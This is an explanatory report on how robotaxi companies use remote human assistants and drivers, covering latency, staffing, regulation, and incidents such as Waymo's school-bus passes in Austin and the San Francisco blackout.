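A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, but there is no minimum standard for how safe that condition has to be. Koopman notes that SAE International requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk "need not be objectively 'minimal'". Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he has pushed for four years to add a floor to the definition, so that some stops would be too dangerous to qualify. He also reports that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which he thinks is unfortunate. The new term would partly address Koopman's complaint, since it doesn't imply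 that the risk is minimal, but it would not add the floor Smith wants.

A floor is a problem when a car can only stop where it is, as when its computers fail. A rule that pushed it to keep going could repeat Cruise's mistake. For the same reason, SAE International's definition reasonably lets the condition vary with the type and extent of the failure. A floor could still apply to working systems, because *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* classifies a stop by an incapacitated system separately, as failure mitigation.

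Smith accepts stopping in some situations. In Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, he is surprised that nobody commanded the confused car to stop where it was so that roadside staff could take over. But he is concerned about a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, while it waits for remote advice. He thinks such a system is arguably Level 3. He would call it Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits.

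Waymo partly answers Smith in its letter. The company says that the ADS keeps control of the driving task while it waits, and that it resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. But an ADS can be in full control of a car stopped in a traffic lane, so this doesn't settle the cases that worry Smith. According to Motional's letter, its cars behave more as Smith describes. They stop when they are unsure, and if remote advice doesn't help, they stay where they are until field staff arrive. Motional calls this a "minimum risk condition", but whether the risk is really minimal depends on where the car stopped.

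The classification matters because a Level 3 system relies on a person who can take over the driving. If Smith is right, a Waymo that waits in a live lane depends on remote staff who give advice but do not drive. Those staff may be slow to respond when many cars send requests at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

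## What do remote human helpers do?

All seven companies that answered Senator Markey's questions employ people who help their vehicles remotely. Nearly all of them only give advice, which can arrive several seconds late without harm if the car is waiting behind a fallen tree. At one company, Tesla, they can also drive the car, and a delay of a third of a second matters when they do.

### Advising, driving and watching

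California's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* regulation, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles updated in April 2026, defines two remote roles. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or a new goal when the vehicle meets a situation it can't manage, or tells it to fall back to a minimal risk condition. A remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time.

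Suppose a robotaxi is stuck behind a broken-down van, and the only way past is over a solid line. A remote assistant can tell the car that it may cross the line, but the automated driving system (ADS) still checks for oncoming traffic and chooses when and where to cross. A remote driver would steer the car past the van and would have to notice an oncoming motorcycle in time to brake.

In continuous monitoring, a person watches one or more vehicles throughout the trip and looks for trouble. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that its staff don't do this and only answer requests. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but get involved only when a car requests help, and it doesn't explain what the monitoring involves. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* cites an Electrek report that Tesla appeared to have employees follow its Austin robotaxis in other cars.

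Monitoring can catch errors that the car's software doesn't detect. If the perception software mistakes a flooded lane for wet asphalt with high confidence, nothing prompts the ADS to request help. But monitoring takes far more staff, and people find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. Before the Tempe crash, the employee assigned to watch the road was mostly looking away.

Some tools fall between advice and driving. Tesla's staff can "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards, and Waymo has a tool that moves a car out of a fast lane at 2 mph with the steering held at a fixed angle. In both cases, a person decides that the car should move now. California's definition of a remote driver covers anyone who performs even part of the driving task in real time, so a regulator could reasonably call the use of either tool remote driving. Waymo doesn't classify its tool that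 way and says it has never used remote driving.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi reaches the fallen tree again, where a worker is waving cars onto the pavement. The companies' letters describe what happens next, which varies slightly from company to company.

The self-driving system sends a request to a remote human helper when extra context might be useful. A Motional car stops before sending one, while a Waymo car may send one even if it could confidently proceed without help.

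Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent trained to answer that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the last passenger left the car dirty. Others involve finding a path round an obstacle. In the tree example, the agent might have to answer whether the worker is directing traffic and whether the car may use the pavement.

The agent then looks at the scene. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned actions. Motional's staff can see only outside the car, not the passengers. Cars from Motional and May Mobility also send a proposed manoeuvre, and the agent either approves it or suggests another. At Waymo, the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission both ways.

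When the answer arrives, the ADS compares it with what its sensors detect at that moment, because the scene may have changed. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so. After helping a car, the agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

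All seven companies say that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible for dangers that the sensors can detect, such as a cyclist or a wall. But the car requests help when it can't resolve a question itself, so it often can't check the agent's answer either. If an agent wrongly says that a worker is waving the robotaxi on, the car can confirm that the pavement is empty but not that it has permission to use it. In Austin, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

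### A path that later cars can reuse

In January 2017 Nissan announced Seamless Autonomous Mobility, a system for sharing one person's advice with many cars. It was based on VERVE, software NASA had developed to supervise distant rovers. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there. Instead, people study a three-dimensional picture of the rover's surroundings and choose a route, which the rover drives by itself.

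Nissan applied the same division of labour to cars. Its example was a crash scene where police use hand signals to direct traffic, perhaps against the lights. The car stops and sends its camera images and sensor data to a "mobility manager", who draws a path round the obstruction. The car follows the path while its own sensors watch for obstacles, then resumes normal driving. The system also sends the path to other cars nearby.

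If 40 cars reach the scene while the path is still valid, the manager answers one request instead of 40. But a path can go out of date when the police reopen the lane or a fire engine parks across the route. A later car would detect the fire engine, but it might not detect that an officer's instructions had changed. Any mistake in the path would also reach all 40 cars, so a shared path needs an expiry time and a way for later cars to report that it may be wrong.

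### Seven companies compared

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, adds figures from follow-up correspondence to those in the letters. In the table, latency is the one-way delay between the car and the staff.

| Operator | What staff may do | Where they work | Driving licence | Latency | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given | None |
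| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | Michigan | US | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst | None |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | None |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US | US | 200 ms | None |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, drive as a last resort | Texas, California | US, held for at least 3 years | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
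| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | None, but an unused tool moves the car at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | US | US | 333 ms at worst | None |

Tesla is the only company that says its staff may drive its cars remotely. They can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at up to 2 mph, and only after every other option has failed. The software limits speed and acceleration, and checks the connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts a command.

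Waymo is the only operator with remote staff abroad. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half of the agents are in the Philippines. A separate team in the US handles collisions and talks to the police.

Markey's office objects that the Philippine staff need only a local driving licence, and that foreign privacy and security laws may apply to their work. Waymo replies that the staff learn the road rules of the places they serve, speak good English and retrain every six months. It also says that it encrypts the connection and that the automated driving system can refuse unsafe guidance. A US licence is weak evidence of skill at this job, since the driving test doesn't include judging a scene from several video feeds. Still, some questions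 depend on local law, and a person who has driven in the US for years has probably seen more of its unusual road arrangements. Neither side gives error rates for staff in the two countries, which would be the most useful evidence.

The companies also differ in how they guard against tiredness. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's shifts last less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, spending several days at one of its centres, and confirmed that its practices followed an industry guideline. An audit like this shows that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, but it doesn't measure how often the staff's advice is right.

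### How often do the cars ask?

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles use remote assistance and what share of the sessions change the car's driving plan. His office reports that all seven refused to disclose how often staff help. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired, as quoted by Futurism, that companies keep such numbers secret because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

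Waymo calls the numbers trade secrets. It also argues that a count of requests is a poor measure of its software, since the cars ask as a precaution and usually resolve the situation themselves. May Mobility says that companies measure assistance differently, so a comparison could be misleading. These are fair objections to ranking companies by the number of requests. But Waymo's point largely doesn't apply to Markey's second question, which covers only requests in which human input changed the car's plan and so excludes those the car resolved by itself.

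Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide

70 × 604,800 ≈ 42 million seconds

of work a week. Waymo was then providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so each trip could use at most about 106 seconds of an agent's time. At more than 4 million miles a week, a trip accounts for about ten miles of driving, including the empty miles, and that takes far longer than 106 seconds. The agents therefore can't be watching every car.

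The limit still allows frequent advice. If an average request takes an agent 20 seconds, agents who are busy half the time would handle about 2.6 requests per trip, and agents who are busy a tenth of the time would handle about one for every two trips. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives no figures.

Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The company attributes the drop to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. These shares don't show how much the total number of interactions has changed. If the number of other interactions stayed the same, the total fell by nearly 90%, but it could have risen if other interactions increased enough.

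The California DMV requires companies to report a "vehicle immobilization", which means a stop in an active lane that ends only when somebody retrieves the vehicle or drives it, in person or remotely. A request that a remote helper resolves with advice doesn't count, so the state's new reports won't show how often that happens.

### How far a car travels while it waits

A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres per second. It travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, Waymo's median one-way delay for staff abroad, and 67 metres if the whole exchange takes five seconds.

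Remote assistance can't prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo and Zoox both say it isn't meant to. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared can stop from 30 mph in about 15 metres, which takes 2.2 seconds. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the car will have stopped or hit the child before any advice arrives.

A remote agent can help before danger becomes imminent, for instance by telling a car to stay out of a closed street. For this kind of help, the speed of the connection matters less than the time a person needs to think. In a five-second exchange with an agent in the Philippines, the images take a quarter of a second to arrive and the answer takes another quarter. The agent spends most of the other 4.5 seconds looking, deciding and responding. Moving the agent to Arizona would save 0.2 seconds, or 4% of the total.

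Markey's office considers the differences in latency a serious risk because a slow connection could give staff an outdated picture of a dangerous scene. It singles out the worst cases of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox. The picture does go out of date, but mostly because of the time the rest of the exchange takes. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves 25 metres during a five-second exchange, and only 1 of those metres is due to the extra 0.2 seconds of latency when the agent is in the Philippines. The car therefore has to check the scene again before it acts, wherever the agent is.

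Waymo and Markey also disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo points out that its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the latency from abroad is two-thirds higher. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the Philippines is about 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, so distance accounts for at least 55 of the 250 milliseconds. Processing and network equipment probably account for most of the delay.

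Waymo's figures are also medians, so half of the messages take longer. The company doesn't give a worst case, although Markey asked for one. A connection that usually takes 150 milliseconds but sometimes freezes for ten seconds would have the same median as one that never freezes.

Several companies' vehicles pull over or stop if the connection fails. Markey's office takes this as evidence that the vehicles rely on remote staff, while the companies say it shows the vehicles are safe without them. Both can be true, because a car may need the connection to finish its trip but not to stop safely.

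### Experiments on delay and awareness

Delay is more dangerous when a person is steering remotely. A remote driver who sees the car drift right steers left. The image doesn't change at once, so the driver steers further left, and the car swings too far. The driver can avoid this by making small corrections and waiting to see their effect, but that works only at low speed.

In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters* (2019), Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive through several scenarios in a simulator with different delays. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse, and delay also reduced their confidence in remote driving. A varying delay was not consistently worse than a steady one.

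At 30 mph, a car travels 4 metres in 300 milliseconds. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it travels 1.3 metres in that time, so the limit removes much of the danger. But Tesla didn't tell Markey how long its delay is, and a car moving at 10 mph can still hurt a nearby pedestrian.

Markey's office cites the 300-millisecond result and then lists the companies' one-way delays. A remote driver has to wait for the image to arrive and the command to travel back, so a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds means a total delay of 300. By that measure, even Waymo's US centres would be too slow for normal remote driving. This supports Waymo's stated reason for avoiding remote driving, which is that remote driving is far more sensitive to latency. The experiment doesn't show that the same delay makes advice dangerous.

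The difficulty for an assistant is to understand a scene that appears on a screen without warning. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long this takes in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road, seen from the driver's position. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a view from above and estimated each car's speed relative to their own.

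In a study about drivers who take over from an automated car, longer clips helped participants place the right number of cars in the right positions, but the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants had to remember a whole scene, whereas a remote assistant can keep looking at the screen, may see labels that the software adds, and usually has one specific question to answer. But the assistant may also need to understand how the scene developed before the request arrived.

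If the results carry over, a person who answers within a few seconds can judge whether a lane is blocked better than whether a gap in moving traffic is large enough. The car's radar already measures speed, so a good request would have the person interpret the worker's gesture and leave the choice of gap to the ADS. Most of the seven companies describe their systems as working roughly this way.

### Rules for remote helpers

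California has the most detailed rules in the US. As part of the safety case, the California DMV now requires each company that runs driverless vehicles to state its average and maximum latency and describe how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. This partly answers Markey's complaint about latency. The requirement doesn't set a limit, so the company still proposes what is acceptable and the DMV reviews it.

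The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the rules for remote staff. Remote drivers and assistants need a valid driving licence, but the department told legislators that a foreign licence counts, so they may work abroad. Assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle, so they can do more than give advice. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, a limit that does not apply to those driving lighter vehicles. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

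Another law, SB 1246, takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the law requires remote drivers to be in the US and hold a licence valid in California. Companies must also have enough communications capacity for the largest possible number of simultaneous remote sessions.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required remote assistants, too, to be in the US and hold a California licence, with at least one assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill treated assistants and remote drivers alike although their tasks are very different.

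The final rule on location covers only remote drivers. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Senator Markey that its staff may drive cars remotely, and those staff already work in the US. Waymo can keep its remote assistants in the Philippines. Even if its 2 mph tool counts as remote driving, Waymo would not have to move any staff, because those who can use the tool also work in the US.

China has adopted the kind of ratio that California dropped. Its transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety staff in designated areas if the city government agrees, with at least one person for every three vehicles. A fixed ratio guarantees that somebody is available, but a fleet that needs help once a month must employ as many people as a fleet of the same size that needs it every hour.

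Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The vehicle has to propose the manoeuvres and supply the data needed to judge them. It must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and go to a minimal risk condition instead if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. German law therefore requires the check that the US companies describe in their letters. A separate German regulation has allowed remote driving since December 2025, for a five-year trial.

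The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licence for companies that operate vehicles with nobody on board responsible for the driving. It leaves most of the detail to later regulations, and the government aims to put the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit remote driving from abroad, partly because the police could not easily enforce British law against a driver in another country.

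One of several proposals in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require everyone who remotely assists, dispatches or drives a driverless truck to be in the US, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Unlike California's law, it covers remote assistants, but Aurora's are all in the US already. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes another bill, which would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support emergency crews, and says it is unlikely to move forward in this Congress.

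In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and was preparing a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, latency and reporting. A reporting rule could reveal how often the cars request help, which none of the companies would tell him. A limit on latency would be harder to justify because his office found no research identifying how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

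## What happens when remote help is wrong or overwhelmed?

Remote help can fail because nobody is free to answer or because the person who answers is wrong. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its staff could answer them, and many cars blocked junctions while they waited. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote agent answered a question wrongly.

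### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

A US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign when children get on or off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and wait until the signals end.

The first federal investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

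NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's cars had long had features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

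By Waymo's account, the cars failed because a change to a different part of the software made one sensible rule (don't block a bus) override another (wait for the children), not because the situation was unfamiliar. Koopman had suspected that end-to-end learning was to blame. Both explanations could be true if the new prediction method was a trained network, but Waymo's is more specific.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes waiting for an active school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

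The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that record illegal passes, listed more violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, counts 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, since installation took until 17 November.

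The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed to ask whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop driving during those hours. According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025), the district reported another violation on 1 December. Every car had the software fix by then, so the old software could not have been the cause.

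Waymo believed that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes in the district by drivers of all kinds. Waymo accounts for a tiny share of them, but also for a small share of Austin's traffic, so a fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encounters. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses its cars had encountered.

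The same letter, dated 3 December, asked what role remote assistance plays near school buses and how the ADS or a remote agent decides that a car may pass one.

### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

Less than six weeks later, a remote agent told a Waymo in Austin that a loading school bus was not one. The road, East Oltorf Street, has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the time as about 7:55 a.m. and sets out the order of events, though not the seconds between them:

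1. A westbound school bus stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. An eastbound Waymo with nobody on board stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
4. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth car passed the bus, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
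6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone. The agent who gave the wrong answer worked at one of Waymo's US centres, so neither a foreign driving licence nor the longer delay from the Philippines played any part, and a faster connection would not have corrected the mistake.

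The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not explained why the agent answered "No", so any explanation is a guess. The question may have contributed because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An agent who saw the bus but couldn't make out the lights had no obviously correct answer. Four drivers had also just passed the bus, which may have made it look as if it had finished loading.

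### Why did the car act on the answer?

All seven companies that replied to Senator Markey said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. When the Waymo moved, it was still using its sensors and could check for a person or vehicle in its path, but there may have been none. According to the recall report, the sensors and software that detect and avoid people were also working normally when cars drove past school buses in the earlier violations. Drivers have to wait for a school bus because a child may run out a moment later, when it is too late to stop, and checking for obstacles in the path doesn't cover that risk.

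The car also had little to check the answer against, because its own software had not determined whether the signals were active. The November fix requires a car to stay stopped for a school bus whose signals are on. If the software relies on the agent's answer to decide whether they are on, a "No" would keep the fix from applying. The NTSB has not confirmed that the software works this way, but it would explain how a car with the fix could pass the bus.

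Some invented figures show why one answer should not have been enough. Suppose the software gives a 90% chance that the signals are on, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. The odds that the signals are on start at 9 to 1. A "No" is 49 times as likely when they are off as when they are on, so the odds become

9 / 49 ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of about 16%. The agent is probably right, and a system that asked only which answer was more likely would drive on. But the two possible mistakes are very unequal. Waiting needlessly for a parked bus costs perhaps a minute, while passing a loading bus can kill a child. If the second mistake is a thousand times worse, the car should go only when the odds are below 1 in 1,000. It would take three independent agents to get there, because a second "No" still leaves the odds at about 1 in 270.

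A car doesn't need three agents if it treats "Yes" and "No" differently. One "Yes" could be enough to keep it stopped, while a "No" would release it only if its own cameras also stopped detecting the signals. However, the car could get stuck behind a broken-down bus whose lights stay on, and would block a lane until a second agent helped. Waymo had added its rule about priority vehicles to prevent such blockages, and Cruise's car dragged a woman while it was trying to clear its lane.

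### Did the recall fix the problem?

A second violation followed on 14 January, near a bus on a special-needs route. By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). That is four more than on 20 November, about nine weeks earlier. At the previous rate of 1.5 a week, and allowing three weeks for holidays, there would have been about nine new incidents. The update may therefore have roughly halved the rate, although the numbers are small and the district can take time to find violations in its recordings.

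Another Waymo passed a bus that was loading passengers on 25 March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* reports that the NTSB added this case to its investigation. The agency is also reviewing cases in Austin where Waymos drove past lowered railway crossing arms and one drove the wrong way on a university campus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. This is hard to reconcile with the figures from the Austin district, which knew of at least 16 violations by 18 November 2025 and had added only a handful by the end of January. NHTSA may know of many later incidents missing from the district's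 published totals, or it may be counting only those that resemble the recalled fault.

Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That would be a real change from the previous autumn, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act. The inquiry should provide a better measure if Waymo discloses how many stopped buses its cars have encountered.

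Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also intends to identify what caused the later incidents. If agents' answers caused many of them, changing the driving software alone won't be enough. The NTSB has described a remote agent's part in only one incident so far.

### Crashes with a remote driver in control

In Austin, the remote agent gave the ADS wrong information, but the ADS drove the car. Tesla's remote employees can also drive its cars themselves, and the company has reported three collisions to NHTSA that happened while one was driving. The first two became public in May 2026, when Tesla stopped censoring the descriptions in its crash reports, according to Electrek (2026).

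| Date | Why the remote driver took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The ADS would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | An employee in the car asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car needed help to leave a cul-de-sac | A tree stump on a grass slope | 2 mph |

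Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the two Austin cars carried a safety monitor but no passengers. The Houston crash injured nobody, according to 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), an article that an AI system compiled from other reports. Tesla's report on the Houston crash was the first of its 22 crash reports to list the driver as remote.

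Both Austin crashes happened just below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. At 9 mph, a car covers 1.2 metres in 300 milliseconds and needs about another 1.4 metres to brake to a stop. A remote driver who sees a fence three metres ahead can avoid hitting it only by reacting almost instantly. The limit kept the speeds low, but nothing in the system prevented the car from hitting a large stationary object. An ADS that stayed active as a check on the remote driver might have prevented the crashes.

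Electrek notes a pattern in which the ADS gets stuck and a remote driver takes over and crashes, but says nobody can calculate a crash rate because Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote drivers take over. Three crashes would be alarming in 30 takeovers but not in 30,000. Even a high rate would be hard to interpret, since remote drivers take over only where the software has already failed. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from an independent newsletter, counts five interventions by remote staff in the latest federal data, but an intervention before a crash doesn't mean the remote driver caused it.

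### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

*Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that Waymo had not trained its cars for the outage on 20 December. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go, a precaution Waymo introduced when its fleet was much smaller. During the outage, so many cars asked at once that the requests piled up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

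The city later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the same figure with stops mistaken for cars, since Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at hundreds of vehicles and one car could stop many times. If all the stops happened at dark signals, there were about 23 stops for every 100 successful crossings.

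In at least 63 cases, somebody had to go out and move the car. Police officers or firefighters moved at least two of the cars. At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and getting in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

The city's dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said they made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency crews. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests from its cars. But 31 calls are few compared with thousands of junction crossings, and a few people assigned only to the hotline could probably have answered them, even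 if others were calling too. The hotline seems to have depended on staff or procedures that the surge had already overwhelmed.

Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic. Koopman told Fortune that the company should have done this as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the cars' software did what its designers intended, but the company lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once.

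Waymo has been reluctant to release details. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* describes a January meeting with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. A Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but still would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity.

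The company declined to give the state comparable figures, but the total number of long stops became public two months later. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles leave out stops that end with remote advice, so they would have covered only about 63 of the nearly 1,600 long stops.

### How a queue grows

An example with invented figures shows how quickly remote staff can fall behind. Suppose 70 agents are on duty and each takes 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. On a normal day, the cars send about 100 requests a minute, so about half the agents are free and almost nobody waits. If a power outage raises that to 300 a minute, the backlog grows by 90 requests every minute.

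Every minute, 90 more requests arrive than the agents can answer. If λ is the number that arrive per minute, μ the number the agents can answer per minute, and t the time in minutes since the surge began, the newest request has to wait

W = (λ − μ) · t / μ

| Minutes since the lights went out | Requests waiting | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 26 seconds |
| 5 | 450 | 2.1 minutes |
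| 10 | 900 | 4.3 minutes |
| 20 | 1,800 | 8.6 minutes |

The wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts, even though the agents never stop working, and requests still have to wait after it ends. If requests fall back to 100 a minute after ten minutes, the agents, who can handle 110 a minute, will answer the last of the 900 waiting requests about eight minutes later.

The formula overstates the queue because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Suppose the 300 requests a minute come from 1,000 cars, each sending one per 3.3 minutes of driving. Once 300 cars are waiting, the other 700 send only 210 requests a minute, the most the agents can handle. The queue then stops growing, and each car waits about a minute and a half. That is better than the table suggests, but nearly a third of the fleet is stationary at any moment, mostly at junctions.

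The jam itself can make this worse, because agents take longer to understand a crowded junction than an empty one. If each answer takes 30 seconds instead of 20, the agents can answer only 140 requests a minute. Then 533 of the 1,000 cars stand still, and each waits almost four minutes, more than twice as long as with 20-second answers.

Waymo's real queue must have differed from this example. If its cars made the 7,000 crossings over six hours, they averaged about 19 a minute. Seventy agents taking 20 seconds per request could easily have answered a question about every crossing. The requests may have come in short bursts, or cars stuck in traffic may have sent many more than one each. Perhaps only some of the agents could answer this kind of question, or each answer took minutes because the agent had to watch for a gap. Twenty agents spending two minutes on each request would clear only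 ten a minute. Waymo hasn't released the figures needed to tell which explanation is right, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Why staffing for the average fails

A company can run a remote centre for months without learning that it is too small. In the example, cars normally send 100 requests a minute. If each car has its own reason for asking, such as a double-parked van or a fallen branch, the requests are independent, and the number per minute has a standard deviation of only about 10 (the square root of 100, for random arrivals). More than 210 requests in a minute would be over 11 standard deviations above the average and would essentially never happen, so seventy agents look like twice as many as the company needs.

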